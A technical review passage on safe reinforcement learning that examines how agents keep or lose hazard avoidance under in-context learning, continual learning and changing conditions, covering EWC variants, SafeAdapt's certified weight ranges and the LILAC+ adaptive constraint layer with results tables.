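An in-context agent can also learn by imitation. In algorithm distillation, a transformer trains on records of another agent learning many tasks, so it imitates how that agent improves as well as its final behaviour. Early safe versions imitated PPO-Lagrangian and did poorly in several environments. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) designed a teacher for unfamiliar tasks. The teacher searches for the goal or the speed limit, exploring more when more budget remains. After finding the goal or first exceeding the limit, it switches to the best known behaviour that fits the budget.

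The study also added a correction called A-Lag, which reduces the probability of actions with a high predicted immediate cost $\hat c(a)$:

$$\pi_\lambda(a) \propto \pi(a)\,e^{-\lambda \hat c(a)}.$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ starts at zero and changes after each episode in proportion to how far the episode's cost was over or under budget. In the grid, for example, an episode with a cost of 11 and a budget of 5 raises $\lambda$ by 0.4. The network's weights stay the same.

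As before, the map environments used central layouts for training and outer layouts for testing, and the running tasks were tested with new speed limits. The grid was larger, with 50 hidden obstacles on 169 cells. Training used 103 goals with three obstacle maps each, and testing used 32 other goals with new maps. The table compares the imitating network alone with the same kind of network plus A-Lag. Reward is averaged over the last three episodes. For Point and Car, it is the share of attempts that reached the goal.

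| Environment | Reward, alone | Reward, A-Lag | Cost, alone | Cost, A-Lag | Over budget, alone (%) | Over budget, A-Lag (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.894 | 0.832 | 3.85 | 3.45 | 22.9 | 18.0 |
| Point | 0.173 | 0.164 | 10.04 | 9.69 | 13.9 | 13.7 |
| Car | 0.489 | 0.461 | 14.77 | 11.80 | 20.7 | 16.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 206.7 | 218.5 | 3.70 | 3.59 | 12.3 | 15.8 |
| Ant | 350.9 | 286.4 | 5.55 | 4.08 | 35.6 | 18.4 |

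A-Lag lowered the average cost in all five environments, but reward also fell in four of them. In the fifth, HalfCheetah, reward rose but the agent went over budget more often. Average cost can therefore fall even when violations become more frequent or larger. In Ant, A-Lag went over budget about half as often, but by 12 units each time instead of 6.

The multiplier does not explain all of these differences. In Ant, a network trained for A-Lag had a lower cost even with the multiplier held at zero, and turning the multiplier on raised the cost from 3.54 to 4.08. A-Lag's advantage also depended on the training data. In an experiment that varied the teacher's skill, A-Lag had the lower cost in only 16 of 25 comparisons. Kwon and colleagues did not compare A-Lag with SCARED or the Q-barrier shield, which learn by interacting with the training environments instead of from recordings.

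### Why some costs come first

The teacher in the distillation study avoids a hidden obstacle only after touching it. A better algorithm could not always avoid this first contact, because the agent has no sensor that distinguishes an obstacle from free floor. If 30% of the cells are obstacles, scattered at random, an agent that crosses five new cells has only a 17% chance of touching no obstacles. After a contact, the agent's history includes the obstacle's location, so the agent can go around it in the next episode.

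Experience from other tasks can help an agent run into fewer hazards early in a new task if it shows where hazards are likely to be. But in these tests that experience could mislead the agent, because obstacles that had clustered near the centre in training were now mostly near the edges.

An agent can also avoid the risk of gathering information by accepting less reward. In the distillation study, a robot had to risk exceeding a hidden speed limit to find out how fast it could go. The limits ranged from half to twice a default value, so a robot that always stayed below half the default would never break one. But where the limit was twice the default, it would use less than a quarter of the speed allowed.

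Learning from costs could in principle extend to a new class of hazard. The network can't see the hidden obstacles, so it has to respond to the cost and its location. It might therefore avoid a live cable after one contact if the contact produced a similar cost. None of these studies tested a new class of hazard, and a hazard that the cost function omits would add no cost to the history.

In all five environments, the agent survives its first contact with the hazard and can use what it learned. If the first contact is catastrophic, as in the Heaven or Hell problem, the agent learns about the hazard too late to prevent the harm.

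## What happens to hazard avoidance when environments arrive in sequence

Several of the agents in the last section trained on many tasks, and the weights that made them safe then stayed fixed. In continual reinforcement learning, the agent keeps training as it moves from one environment to the next, and it loses access to the earlier ones. Training in a new environment can change the weights that kept the agent away from a hazard in an old one.

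### How new learning undoes old avoidance

Suppose a robot scores the cell ahead of it as

$$\text{score} = w_r \times \text{red} + w_g \times \text{glowing},$$

where each feature is 1 if the cell has it and 0 if not. Bare floor scores 0, and the robot prefers cells with higher scores. In the first building, lava is red and glows. Training sets both weights to −1, so lava scores −2 and the robot avoids it. In the second building, a red carpet leads to the goal and nothing glows. Stepping on the carpet pays, so training raises $w_r$ to 1.5. When the robot returns to the first building, lava scores 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, and the robot now prefers it to bare floor.

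Weights of 1.5 and −3 would have worked in both buildings, scoring the carpet 1.5 and lava −1.5. But nothing in the second building would have led training to change $w_g$. Alternating between the buildings would have let training fit the weights to both. Agents that learn many tasks together avoid the problem for this reason, as Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) explain in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. The sudden loss is usually called catastrophic forgetting, even when it doesn't cause an irreversible accident.

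The new reward can also directly encourage hazardous behaviour. For example, a running robot may earn more reward the faster it goes but be penalised above a speed limit. If it loses a leg, it may be too slow to reach the limit. With no violations, an adjustable penalty can shrink to zero, as it does for a hazard class missing from training. Meanwhile, the robot earns more reward by pushing harder with its remaining leg. Once repaired, it may exceed a speed limit that it used to obey.

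An agent can also violate a safety constraint after a change without having forgotten anything, because its actions now have different effects. A repaired robot may run too fast because the same push now moves it further, just as a driver who brakes at the usual distance on ice can hit an obstacle.

Ordinary continual learning benchmarks cannot separate these causes because they score only task performance. *COOM* (Tomilin, Fang and colleagues, 2023), for example, measures average performance, forgetting and forward transfer on sequences of Doom scenarios, using a success score such as distance covered or enemies killed. Some scenarios contain pits or lava, but the benchmark includes the penalty for touching them in the reward and does not separately record how often agents touch them.

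### Protecting the weights that mattered

Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed a remedy called elastic weight consolidation (EWC). When the agent finishes task A, the method stores its weights $w^{\text{old}}$ and estimates how important each one was. While the agent learns task B, training minimises

$$L_B(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w_i^{\text{old}})^2.$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on task B. The second acts like a spring on each weight, pulling it back towards its old value. The importance $F_i$ sets the stiffness of each spring, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength. With $\lambda = 100$, moving a weight by 0.2 adds a penalty of 1.0 if its importance is 0.5, but only 0.02 if its importance is 0.01. If task B pushes both weights with a constant force of 3, the important one moves by 0.06 before its spring balances the push, and the unimportant one moves by 3.

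The importance comes from the Fisher information, estimated from $N$ states and actions recorded in the old task:

$$F_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n g_{i,n}^2, \qquad g_{i,n} = \frac{\partial \log \pi(a_n \mid s_n)}{\partial w_i}.$$

Here $g_{i,n}$ is the rate at which the log-probability of the $n$th recorded action changes with weight $i$. A weight is important if a small change to it would noticeably alter the probabilities of the actions the agent took. In the two buildings, both weights affect whether the robot steps into lava, so EWC would hold $w_r$ near −1. The robot would stay off the lava but might also avoid the carpet.

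Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on sets of ten Atari games, where human-level play earned the maximum score of 1 per game. The agent's total score stayed below 1 out of 10 without EWC, but with it the agent learned several games and could still play them later. In COOM, EWC reduced average forgetting from 0.53 under ordinary training to zero, but agents that used it learned new tasks more slowly than agents that started from scratch.

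The more serious limitation for safety is that $F_i$ depends only on what the agent did. The formula has no cost term, so EWC protects a habit of speeding as strongly as a habit of slowing down.

### Damaged robots and a coffee mug

Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025), in *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control*, tested whether agents could stay both skilled and safe through a sequence of tasks. They compared three algorithms on two simulated robots with speed limits. Coursey and colleagues (2026) added a robot arm and five more algorithms.

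The first robot is a two-legged cheetah. It earns reward for running forward, minus a penalty for effort, and incurs a cost of 1 for each time step above 3.21 m/s. Its body changes every million steps, in this order: intact, no back leg, intact, no front leg, no back leg, intact, no front leg, intact. The second robot, a four-legged ant, goes through the same sequence but loses two legs at a time, and its limit is 2.62 m/s. The changes are deliberately drastic because the 2025 study found that with milder ones, such as altered mass or friction, an agent could learn a single policy for every task and so had nothing to forget.

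The arm has to close a tap, push a button and close a drawer, then do all three again, with two million steps for each task. A coffee mug stands between the arm and its goal, at a random position that the agent observes. The cost at each step is the mug's tilt in degrees. A mug lying flat on the table adds 90 to the total cost at each step, and the episode continues, so the total keeps growing unless the arm sets the mug upright.

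The safety rule never changes within a sequence, and no new type of hazard appears. The running robots face a known hazard under changed dynamics, while the arm faces one during a new task. EWC stores the weights each time the environment signals a new task.

### What the algorithms kept

The eight algorithms include plain PPO, which ignores cost, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which restricts each update so that expected cost in the current task stays below a limit. PPO-Lagrangian and a variant, CPPO-PID, adjust a penalty on cost. PPO with EWC and PPO with experience replay, which mixes stored data from old tasks into training, are designed to prevent forgetting but ignore cost. Safe EWC and Cost-Fisher EWC (CF-EWC) combine EWC with information about cost. Coursey and colleagues ran each algorithm with five random seeds, except that replay ran out of memory on the ant and the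 arm.

The table shows results for four of the algorithms, averaged over tasks and seeds. The first figure is final reward for the running robots and success rate for the arm. The costs of speeding and tilting are on different scales, so they are comparable only within one environment.

| Environment | Algorithm | Reward or success | Normalised forgetting | Total cost (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
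| Cheetah | PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 ± 2,759 |
| | CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 ± 110 |
| | PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 ± 3,476 |
| | Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 ± 452 |
| Ant | PPO | 3,282 | 0.022 | 9,181 ± 3,031 |
| | CPO | 2,709 | 0.303 | 886 ± 86 |
| | PPO with EWC | 3,645 | 0.008 | 11,062 ± 2,273 |
| | Safe EWC | 2,690 | 0.051 | 312 ± 66 |
| Arm | PPO | 89% | 0.440 | 112,210 ± 245,724 |
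| | CPO | 85% | 0.560 | 68,818 ± 92,071 |
| | PPO with EWC | 88% | 0.366 | 130,253 ± 207,225 |
| | Safe EWC | 14% | 0.070 | 25,014 ± 23,110 |

Remembering a task did not make the agents safe. On the ant, PPO with EWC forgot almost nothing and earned more reward than plain PPO, but its cost was 20% higher. It had kept and improved a fast gait that broke the speed limit.

CPO had much lower costs than PPO but forgot the most in all three environments. Coursey and colleagues describe a fundamental tension between keeping safety constraints and preventing forgetting, but their results for the other two safe algorithms make this less clear. On the cheetah, CPPO-PID had the same forgetting score as PPO, 0.242, with a cost of only 577. On the ant, both CPPO-PID and PPO-Lagrangian forgot slightly less than PPO. CPO builds on a different learning algorithm and learned the ant's tasks faster, so it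 had more performance to lose each time the task changed. This may explain its forgetting better than its safety constraint does.

The differences in cost on the arm are also uncertain. For PPO, CPO and PPO with EWC, the standard deviation exceeds the mean, partly because it includes differences between tasks as well as between seeds. Adding EWC to PPO increased cost by 16%, which is small relative to this spread and so is weak evidence that EWC raises cost.

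### Cost in the reward

Safe EWC combines EWC with a fixed penalty inside the reward:

$$r_{\text{safe}}(s, a) = r(s, a) - \beta\, C(s, a), \qquad \beta = 5.$$

This means that, ignoring the penalty for effort, the cheetah receives a reward of about 3.2 per step at the speed limit but 4 − 5 = −1 at 4 m/s. It would have to exceed 8.2 m/s to receive more than it does at the limit. EWC then protects a policy that has learned to stay below the limit. Compared with PPO with EWC, total cost fell by 94% on the cheetah and 97% on the ant, while final reward fell by 20% and 26%.

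With the same penalty, the arm succeeded on only 39% of attempts at the button, 3% at the tap and none at the drawer. Coursey and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of balancing safety with success in this environment. The size of the penalty may also have contributed. In the 2025 study, they chose $\beta = 5$ for the running robots by dividing the highest reward by the highest cost, and they used the same value for the arm. But the cost of speeding is 1 per step, while the cost of a fallen mug is 90, or 450 after weighting. An arm can avoid this penalty by staying away from the mug, but then it has trouble reaching a goal on the other side. The penalty cannot be the whole explanation, because the two algorithms with adjustable penalties did no better, with success rates of 12% for PPO-Lagrangian and 1% for CPPO-PID.

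Coursey and colleagues also tried adding $\beta$ times the cost to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. On the cheetah, the total cost went back up to 6,423. They suggest that the cost term was too weak compared with the other terms in the loss. A simpler explanation is that the penalty had no effect at all, since the reward, forgetting and cost all match those of PPO with EWC to the last digit. A cost that the agent has already incurred is a fixed number, so adding it to the loss does not change the gradient. Subtracting it from the reward does affect training, because PPO makes actions with higher reward more likely.

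### Cost in the importance of weights

CF-EWC leaves the reward alone and changes the importance of each weight:

$$F_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \frac{g_{i,n}^2}{1 + c_n},$$

where $c_n$ is the cost of the recorded step and $g_{i,n}$ is the same rate of change as in ordinary EWC. A step without cost counts fully, a speeding step counts half, and a step with the mug flat on the table counts 1/91. The idea is to protect the weights behind safe behaviour and let the agent change those behind unsafe behaviour.

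It did not keep the agents safe. Total cost was 6,294 on the cheetah, 11,209 on the ant and 126,259 on the arm, all close to the figures for PPO with EWC. Coursey and colleagues conclude that allowing an agent to forget unsafe behaviour is not enough to prevent that behaviour.

The formula suggests that this happens because lowering a weight's importance lets it change more freely but does not determine the direction of the change. The current task's reward determines the direction, and it still favours running faster, while nothing in the loss penalises cost. The method can also fail to single out unsafe behaviour. If the cheetah speeds throughout the recorded episode, every step counts half as much, so every weight's importance is halved, which is the same as halving $\lambda$. And since the same weights usually affect both safe and unsafe actions, freeing a weight because of an unsafe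 action can also disturb safe ones.

### Violations at task changes

A total for the whole task does not show when violations occur, so Coursey and colleagues looked at the arm's cost around the change from the tap task to the button task. CPO's cost jumped at the first change, even though the rule about the mug stayed the same. It jumped again when the button task returned after four million steps of training on the drawer and the tap. Safe EWC's cost did not jump at either point. In plots covering a longer stretch of training, however, cost rose at the start of tasks for CPO, PPO with EWC and Safe EWC.

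The first jump is weak evidence of forgetting, because reaching for a button takes different movements from closing a tap, and the agent had never practised them around the mug. The second jump is stronger evidence, because the agent had already learned this task and succeeded at it nearly every time by the end of training. Coursey and colleagues conclude that CPO forgets its safety constraint when the reward changes. But the agent's success rate on the button task also fell between visits, by 24 percentage points on average, so it may have knocked the mug partly because it had become less skilled at the task.

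CPO's design makes such a jump likely. Its constraint concerns expected cost in the current task, so while it learns to close the drawer, no term in its objective preserves safety at the button. *SafeAdapt* (2026), one of several methods designed to preserve safety on earlier tasks, keeps new weights within a region certified as safe for the earlier task. CPO also needs new data when the button returns before it can correct its behaviour. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, describes how this delay produces bursts of unsafe behaviour and proposes tightening constraints when a forecast change is too fast for the agent.

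A burst of spills can be harmful even if the average rate is low. Each visit to a task on the arm lasts 4,000 episodes. If the arm spilled the mug in each of the first 20 and never again, it would average one spill per 200 episodes, which is within a limit of one per 100. But someone who used the arm only on the day of the change would see a spill every time.

Safe EWC avoided the jumps, but its total cost on the button task was about 42,200, compared with 8,400 for CPO and 4,300 for plain PPO, which ignores the mug. PPO and CPO learned to push the button reliably, and an arm that moves efficiently to its goal may knock the mug less often than one that never masters the movement. The spreads are again large, but these totals do not suggest that Safe EWC was safer overall on this task.

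### Measuring whether safety lasts

The forgetting scores track reward or success, so they can miss a loss of safety. They can also be misleading for an agent that learned little in the first place, because normalising divides the change in performance by the amount learned. On the arm, CPPO-PID succeeded about 1% of the time, and its success rate changed by no more than about one percentage point on any task. Because both quantities were tiny, its normalised forgetting score was −0.618, which looks like a large improvement between visits.

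The jumps in CPO's cost informally measure forgotten safety, but for only one task. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that improve themselves, recommends testing immediately after each update, because an average for the final policy hides early failures. It also recommends returning to earlier conditions to check whether safety has lasted.

Such tests would also need to account for skill, because a slow robot cannot break a speed limit. Plain PPO's total cost was about 20,000 on the intact cheetah but only 900 on the cheetah without a front leg, although it was not trained to limit cost on either. Experience replay had a low cost of 667 and the lowest forgetting score on the cheetah because it had learned too little to run fast or to forget much. Its reward was only 505, less than a quarter of PPO's.

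The same effect complicates the comparison between Safe EWC and CPO. On the cheetah without a front leg, the 2025 study found a total cost of 17 for Safe EWC and 630 for CPO, but also reported that the Safe EWC robot was slower. The 2026 study found the reverse, with 359 for Safe EWC and 39 for CPO. The standard deviation for Safe EWC was 613, so a few bad runs may explain the change. On the ant, CPO learned to walk well much earlier, which gave it more time at speeds where it could break the limit.

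The ant results are still the best evidence for Safe EWC. Safe EWC and CPO finished with almost the same reward, but Safe EWC's total cost was about a third of CPO's. According to the 2025 study, its cost was also lower once both had learned to move well. Part of this difference may arise because CPO had no incentive to reduce its cost below the limit of 25, whereas Safe EWC lost reward for every violation. The later study's ant results are the same as the earlier study's, so they are not an independent check on CPO.

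### Starting from a safe policy

In these experiments, PPO with EWC never had a safe policy to protect. Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when it has one in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*. They trained a robot arm to reach four targets in a simulator with widely varied physics, with a cost if a joint reached its safety limit. They then trained the policy further on one target at a time, in a more realistic simulation and on a real arm, and ran each version with five seeds.

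Two versions continued to learn from reward alone, one of them with EWC. Both earned slightly more reward at first, but they learned to speed up and overshoot the target, which drove the joints to their limits, and they did not recover. EWC failed to preserve safety even though the policy it protected had trained with a safety constraint, because the penalty allowed enough change for the new reward to undo the cautious behaviour. Josifovski and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$, and a stronger penalty might have kept the policy closer to its original behaviour.

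Two further versions learned from both reward and cost, one with EWC and one without. On average, both met a cost limit ten times stricter than in the original training. The version without EWC adapted faster but became specialised in its current target and did much worse on the other three. The version with EWC did nearly as well on the others as on the current one, and only this version improved on the original policy across all four targets combined. The cost signal therefore kept the arm safe while it adapted, and EWC preserved what it had learned about the other targets. However, the arm often stayed safe by slowing down or stopping short of the target.

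The four targets were part of the original training, and Josifovski and colleagues assume that changes in the real arm stay within the range of the simulator's physics, so their test is milder than one in which an agent loses a leg.

### Larger networks

The networks in the 2026 study by Coursey and colleagues had layers of only 32 to 128 units, which gives them little capacity for separate skills. Large models may behave differently. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) concerns robot policies built on models already trained on internet images and text, and *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) describes such models as natural continual learners when they train with reinforcement learning. If they retain old tasks, they might also retain old safety rules. But retaining a task does not show that a model has retained the safety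 rules, since the ant trained with PPO and EWC remembered how to run and still broke the speed limit.

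## Ways to keep old safety while adapting

*Safe Policy Search for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Sublinear Regret* (Bou Ammar, Tutunov and Eaton, 2015) describes an early attempt to enforce hard safety limits over a sequence of tasks. The method moves the policy's parameters back into a safe region after each update. Such a limit is stronger than a penalty like EWC's, which a large enough reward can outweigh. In a test with simulated quadrotors, the parameters were inside the safe region after one observation of the task, while two methods without the limits needed 545 and 510 observations. But the designer had to know in advance which parameter values were safe. That may be feasible for a simple controller, but nobody can specify safe ranges by hand for the thousands of weights in a neural network.

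### A box around the safe weights

The method in *SafeAdapt* computes such ranges from a list of forbidden actions. Suppose a robot has learned to avoid a lava cell in the middle of a five-by-five grid and now has to learn a new task. The method has four steps.

1. The designer supplies a rule that labels every pair of state and action. A pair is unsafe if the action has any chance of leading to an unsafe state at the next step. Moving left is unsafe, for example, when the lava is directly to the left.
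2. The method lists the states in which at least one action is unsafe. Here they are the four cells next to the lava, each with one unsafe move and three safe ones.
3. It checks that the trained policy gives its highest probability to a safe action in every listed state, and stops if this isn't the case. Otherwise it assigns each weight in the network a range around its current value. It makes these ranges as wide as it can while still proving that every policy within them acts safely in the listed states.
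4. The agent trains on the new task with an ordinary algorithm, which was PPO in the experiments. After each update, the method moves any weight that has left its range back to the nearest end of it.

Together, the ranges form a box with one dimension for each weight. For example, a weight of 0.40 might have a certified range of 0.35 to 0.45. If an update would raise the weight to 0.52, the method sets it to 0.45 instead, however much reward the higher value would bring.

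The designer needs to know which actions to forbid, but not the full dynamics of the environment. Because the weights themselves are safe, the agent does not need a shield to check its actions in the old task.

### Checking every network in the box

Because a box contains infinitely many networks, the method checks them all at once using interval bound propagation, which runs the network's calculation with ranges in place of single numbers. At each layer, it works out the lowest and highest value each unit could take for any weights in the box, then passes those ranges to the next layer. The last layer gives a range for each action's score. If some safe action's lowest possible score is above the highest possible score of every unsafe action, every network in the box acts safely in that state.

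Here is an invented example with a single layer. Each action's score is its weight multiplied by an input of 2. The action "up" is safe, and "left" leads into the lava. If the weight for "up" lies between 0.35 and 0.45, its score lies between 0.70 and 0.90. If the weight for "left" lies between 0.10 and 0.30, its score lies between 0.20 and 0.60. The box passes because the lowest score for "up", 0.70, is above the highest score for "left", 0.60. If the weight range for "up" were 0.25 to 0.55, its score could fall to 0.50 and the box would fail.

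The calculation can also reject a safe box, because it ignores how the ranges are connected. Suppose a unit's output lies between 1 and 3, the score for "up" equals that output, and the score for "left" is half of it. "Up" always scores higher, but the ranges 1 to 3 and 0.5 to 1.5 overlap, so the check fails. These errors never make an unsafe box pass, but they add up from layer to layer. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, developed the general technique behind SafeAdapt. They warn that the early layers of a deep network can become effectively frozen, because ranges there contribute most to the uncertainty in the output.

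To widen the box, the search also needs a measure of safety that changes smoothly, and "the most probable action is safe" is either true or false. SafeAdapt uses the total probability of the safe actions, which can be misleading on its own. Suppose two safe actions have probabilities of 45% and 15%, and an unsafe one has 40%. The most probable action is safe. If the probabilities change to 38%, 23% and 39%, the safe total rises from 60% to 61%, but the most probable action is now the unsafe one. The method therefore requires the safe total to exceed

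$$\frac{M}{1+M},$$

where $M$ is the largest number of safe actions in any listed state. In the lava grid, $M$ is 3 and the threshold is 75%. If three safe moves share more than 75%, at least one of them has more than 25%, while the unsafe move has less than 25%.

### Frozen Lake and Poisoned Apple

*SafeAdapt* tests the method in two small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a four-by-four grid to a goal without falling into a hole. In Poisoned Apple, it collects good apples on a five-by-five grid and avoids poisoned ones. The holes or apples are in different places in the old and new tasks. Before adapting, every agent was safe in all the listed states of the old task. The table shows results after training on the new task, averaged over ten runs.

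| Environment | Method | Old task: listed states with a safe choice (%) | Old task: safe episodes (%) | Old task: reward | New task: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | No protection | 88 | 10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| | EWC | 94 | 60 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| | SafeAdapt | 100 | 100 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple | No protection | 93 | 100 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| | EWC | 93 | 100 | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| | SafeAdapt | 100 | 100 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

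With EWC, the Frozen Lake agents still chose safely in 94% of the listed states, but 40% of their episodes on the old map were unsafe. A single wrong choice on an agent's usual route is enough to make an episode unsafe. SafeAdapt prevented every fall on the old map without reducing performance on the new one.

The benefit was smaller in Poisoned Apple, where even the unprotected agents collected no poisoned apples when they returned to the old task. The certificate therefore mattered only in states the agents did not reach. All three methods also lost about half of the original reward of 1.96, because the box keeps the agent's choices safe but does not preserve its skill at the old task.

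The safety gap remained on larger lakes. On an eight-by-eight map, 12% of the EWC agents' episodes in the old task were safe, compared with 100% for SafeAdapt. SafeAdapt's success rate on the new task fell to 88%, while the other methods stayed at 100%. This is weak evidence that the box had begun to block learning, because a single failure in eight runs would produce the same average and standard deviation.

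SafeAdapt uses safety labels that EWC does not, so some of its advantage may come from this extra information rather than the hard limit. The experiments also tested EWC with only one penalty strength. A stronger penalty might have preserved more safety, though perhaps with worse performance on the new task.

### What the guarantee covers

The theorem guarantees that every policy in the box chooses a safe action in every listed state of the old task. This holds throughout training on the new task and for any starting position, so nobody has to retest the agent after each update. The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and actions, with at least one safe action in each listed state.

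The guarantee also assumes that the agent is greedy, meaning it always takes the most probable action. A policy that gives one safe move a 40% probability and the move into lava 30% therefore counts as safe, but an agent that samples from those probabilities would enter the lava on about three in ten visits to that cell. PPO samples its actions during training, so the guarantee would not protect an agent that resumed training in the old environment.

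The labels account for only the next step, so they can miss hazards that take several steps to cause harm. In CoinRun, the rule would label a fatal take-off safe, and the agent would then be in mid-air with no safe action left, which breaks an assumption of the theorem. *SafeAdapt* suggests deriving the labels from a shield that checks more than one step ahead.

The labels also describe the old dynamics, so the list leaves out any cell that becomes dangerous only when the floor ices over.

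The guarantee does not cover hazards that first appear in the new task. On the new Frozen Lake map, the agent has to learn about the new holes by trial and error, like any PPO agent, and it can fall into them while it learns.

In a continuous environment, the method cannot list every dangerous state. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certify their boxes on a sample of test cases instead, which gives a probabilistic guarantee. With $N$ independent cases and a confidence of $1-\beta$, the failure rate certified on the sample has to be below the permitted rate by at least

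$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}.$$

For 1,000 cases and 95% confidence, this margin is 3.9 percentage points. That may be acceptable for an image classifier that can make some errors, but it is not enough to certify a failure rate of zero. The sample also has to represent the cases the network will face, but an agent visits different states whenever its policy changes. SafeAdapt avoids this problem by covering every dangerous state, even those the agent is unlikely to visit.

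### When the box is too small

The theorem does not guarantee that the box contains a policy that can solve the new task. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues showed how restrictive a box can be by training a network to recognise handwritten digits, one pair at a time. When they computed the box without considering the next pair, the network's accuracy on that pair was only 20%. Accuracy rose to 73% when they used a small amount of data from the next pair to identify the weights it depended on, froze 82.5% of the weights and left room for the important ones to change.

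A larger box is not always more useful, because the search tends to widen the ranges of weights that hardly affect the output, while the weights that the next task needs stay almost fixed. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that the most useful boxes appeared early in the search, so their method saves several as it runs and picks among them later.

The box also shrinks as tasks accumulate. After the second task, the method computes a new box around the current weights and keeps only its overlap with the old one. Suppose the weight that ended at 0.45 has a range of 0.41 to 0.49 for the second task. The overlap with its original range is 0.41 to 0.45. The weight now has 0.04 of room instead of 0.10, and it can only move down. SafeAdapt's experiments change the task only once, so they do not show how quickly an agent would run out of room.

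### Constraints that follow the context

A fixed box is little help if the old rule itself becomes unsafe, as when a following distance that suits light traffic is too short for heavy traffic. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) describes LILAC+, a safety layer that changes the constraints as conditions change. The test case is a simulated car merging onto a highway, and the context consists of traffic density, the aggressiveness of other drivers and sensor noise. A detector identifies the current context, and a forecaster predicts the next ones from how often each context has followed another. LILAC+ then sets three kinds of constraint.

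Context-based constraints set safety margins for the current and predicted conditions. In the merging task, they cover the gap to the car in front, the gap needed to merge, the time to collision and the closing speed. For example, the car might need a gap of 20 metres in light traffic and 40 metres in heavy traffic.

Adaptation-speed constraints apply when conditions are about to change faster than the agent can adapt. They depend on the ratio

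$$\rho = \frac{v^{\text{req}}}{v^{\text{cap}}},$$

where $v^{\text{req}}$ is the predicted speed of the change and $v^{\text{cap}}$ is the speed that the agent can handle. LILAC+ estimates $v^{\text{cap}}$ from the largest recent change that it coped with without emergency measures. If the forecast is a shift of 6 units over 10 steps, $v^{\text{req}}$ is 0.6. With a $v^{\text{cap}}$ of 0.4, the ratio is 1.5, and LILAC+ tightens the margins because this is above 1.

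Soft-to-hard constraints turn a budget for total cost into a limit on the cost of each step:

$$\tau = \frac{B}{N} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha R + \beta \max(0,\ \rho - 1)}.$$

$B$ is the remaining budget, $N$ the number of steps left, $R$ the predicted risk, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. With a budget of 5 for 100 steps, the limit starts at 0.05 per step. If $R$ is 0.5, $\rho$ is 1.5 and both weights are 1, the limit falls to 0.025. If a collision uses 1 unit of the budget, this limit rules out any action that LILAC+ predicts will cause a collision, even though the budget alone would allow five collisions.

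An action has to satisfy all three kinds of constraint. If the policy proposes one that doesn't, LILAC+ works like a shield and replaces it with a cautious alternative. It can also use the constraints to penalise unsafe behaviour during training.

### Merging onto a highway

Tomashevskiy tested LILAC+ in stable conditions, under changes like those in training, and under changes not seen in training. Across these conditions, it had fewer violations than agents with fixed constraints or no constraints, and its reward remained competitive. The table gives averages over 30 runs for the strongest changes. A violation is a time step on which the car broke a safety rule, and clearance measures the safety buffer the car kept.

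| Method | Violations | Reward | Clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.1 | 177.6 | 1,857 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.76 | 119.5 | 2,024 |
| LILAC+ | 1.55 | 109.7 | 1,913 |

Fixed constraints accounted for most of the improvement, removing 97% of the violations. Adapting the constraints removed about two-thirds of the remaining violations but reduced reward by 8%. LILAC+ also kept less clearance than the fixed constraints did, which suggests that it was cautious when caution mattered rather than simply applying stricter limits everywhere. Versions with only some of the three kinds of constraint had more violations than the full system.

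The study does not compare LILAC+ with established safe reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO-Lagrangian. It also does not test whether the policy forgets. If an earlier context returns and the detector recognises it, LILAC+ can restore the matching constraints even if the policy has forgotten how to act safely. But *SafeAdapt* points out that filtering actions in this way can hide forgetting instead of preventing it, so the policy may be unsafe without the filter.

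### When detection or the forecast is wrong

An error in the context leads to the wrong constraints. If LILAC+ misclassifies heavy traffic as light and requires a gap of 20 metres instead of 40, it will approve a merge into a gap of 25 metres. The opposite error makes the car wait for a larger gap than it needs, and may leave it with no permitted action. LILAC+ then relies on its fallback, but Tomashevskiy acknowledges that the system cannot guarantee safety if no safe fallback exists.

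The experiment did little to test detection errors, because the detector read the context directly from the simulator. A real car would have to infer traffic density and the mood of other drivers from its sensors, which may be least reliable when conditions are changing.

Forecasts are likely to fail on unfamiliar changes. The forecaster relies on past transitions and predicts that the current context will continue unless recent observations point to a change, so it will probably predict no change before a sudden change of a kind it has never recorded. In that case $v^{\text{req}}$ is zero and the adaptation-speed constraint does not tighten anything, even though it is meant for this situation. The context-based constraints can still respond once the detector detects the new conditions, but by then the car may already be too close to another car.

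The held-out changes also involved known properties of traffic, so they tested a known hazard under changed conditions rather than a new class of hazard, such as a pedestrian on the highway.

### What each method needs to know

SafeAdapt needs a policy that is already safe in the old task and a label for every state and action there. It needs no information about the new task, although a sample could help shape the box. LILAC+ needs no list of states, but its designer must decide which conditions matter, how to measure them and which margins suit each one. LILAC+ also needs a fallback that is safe in practice and a record of past changes for its forecasts.

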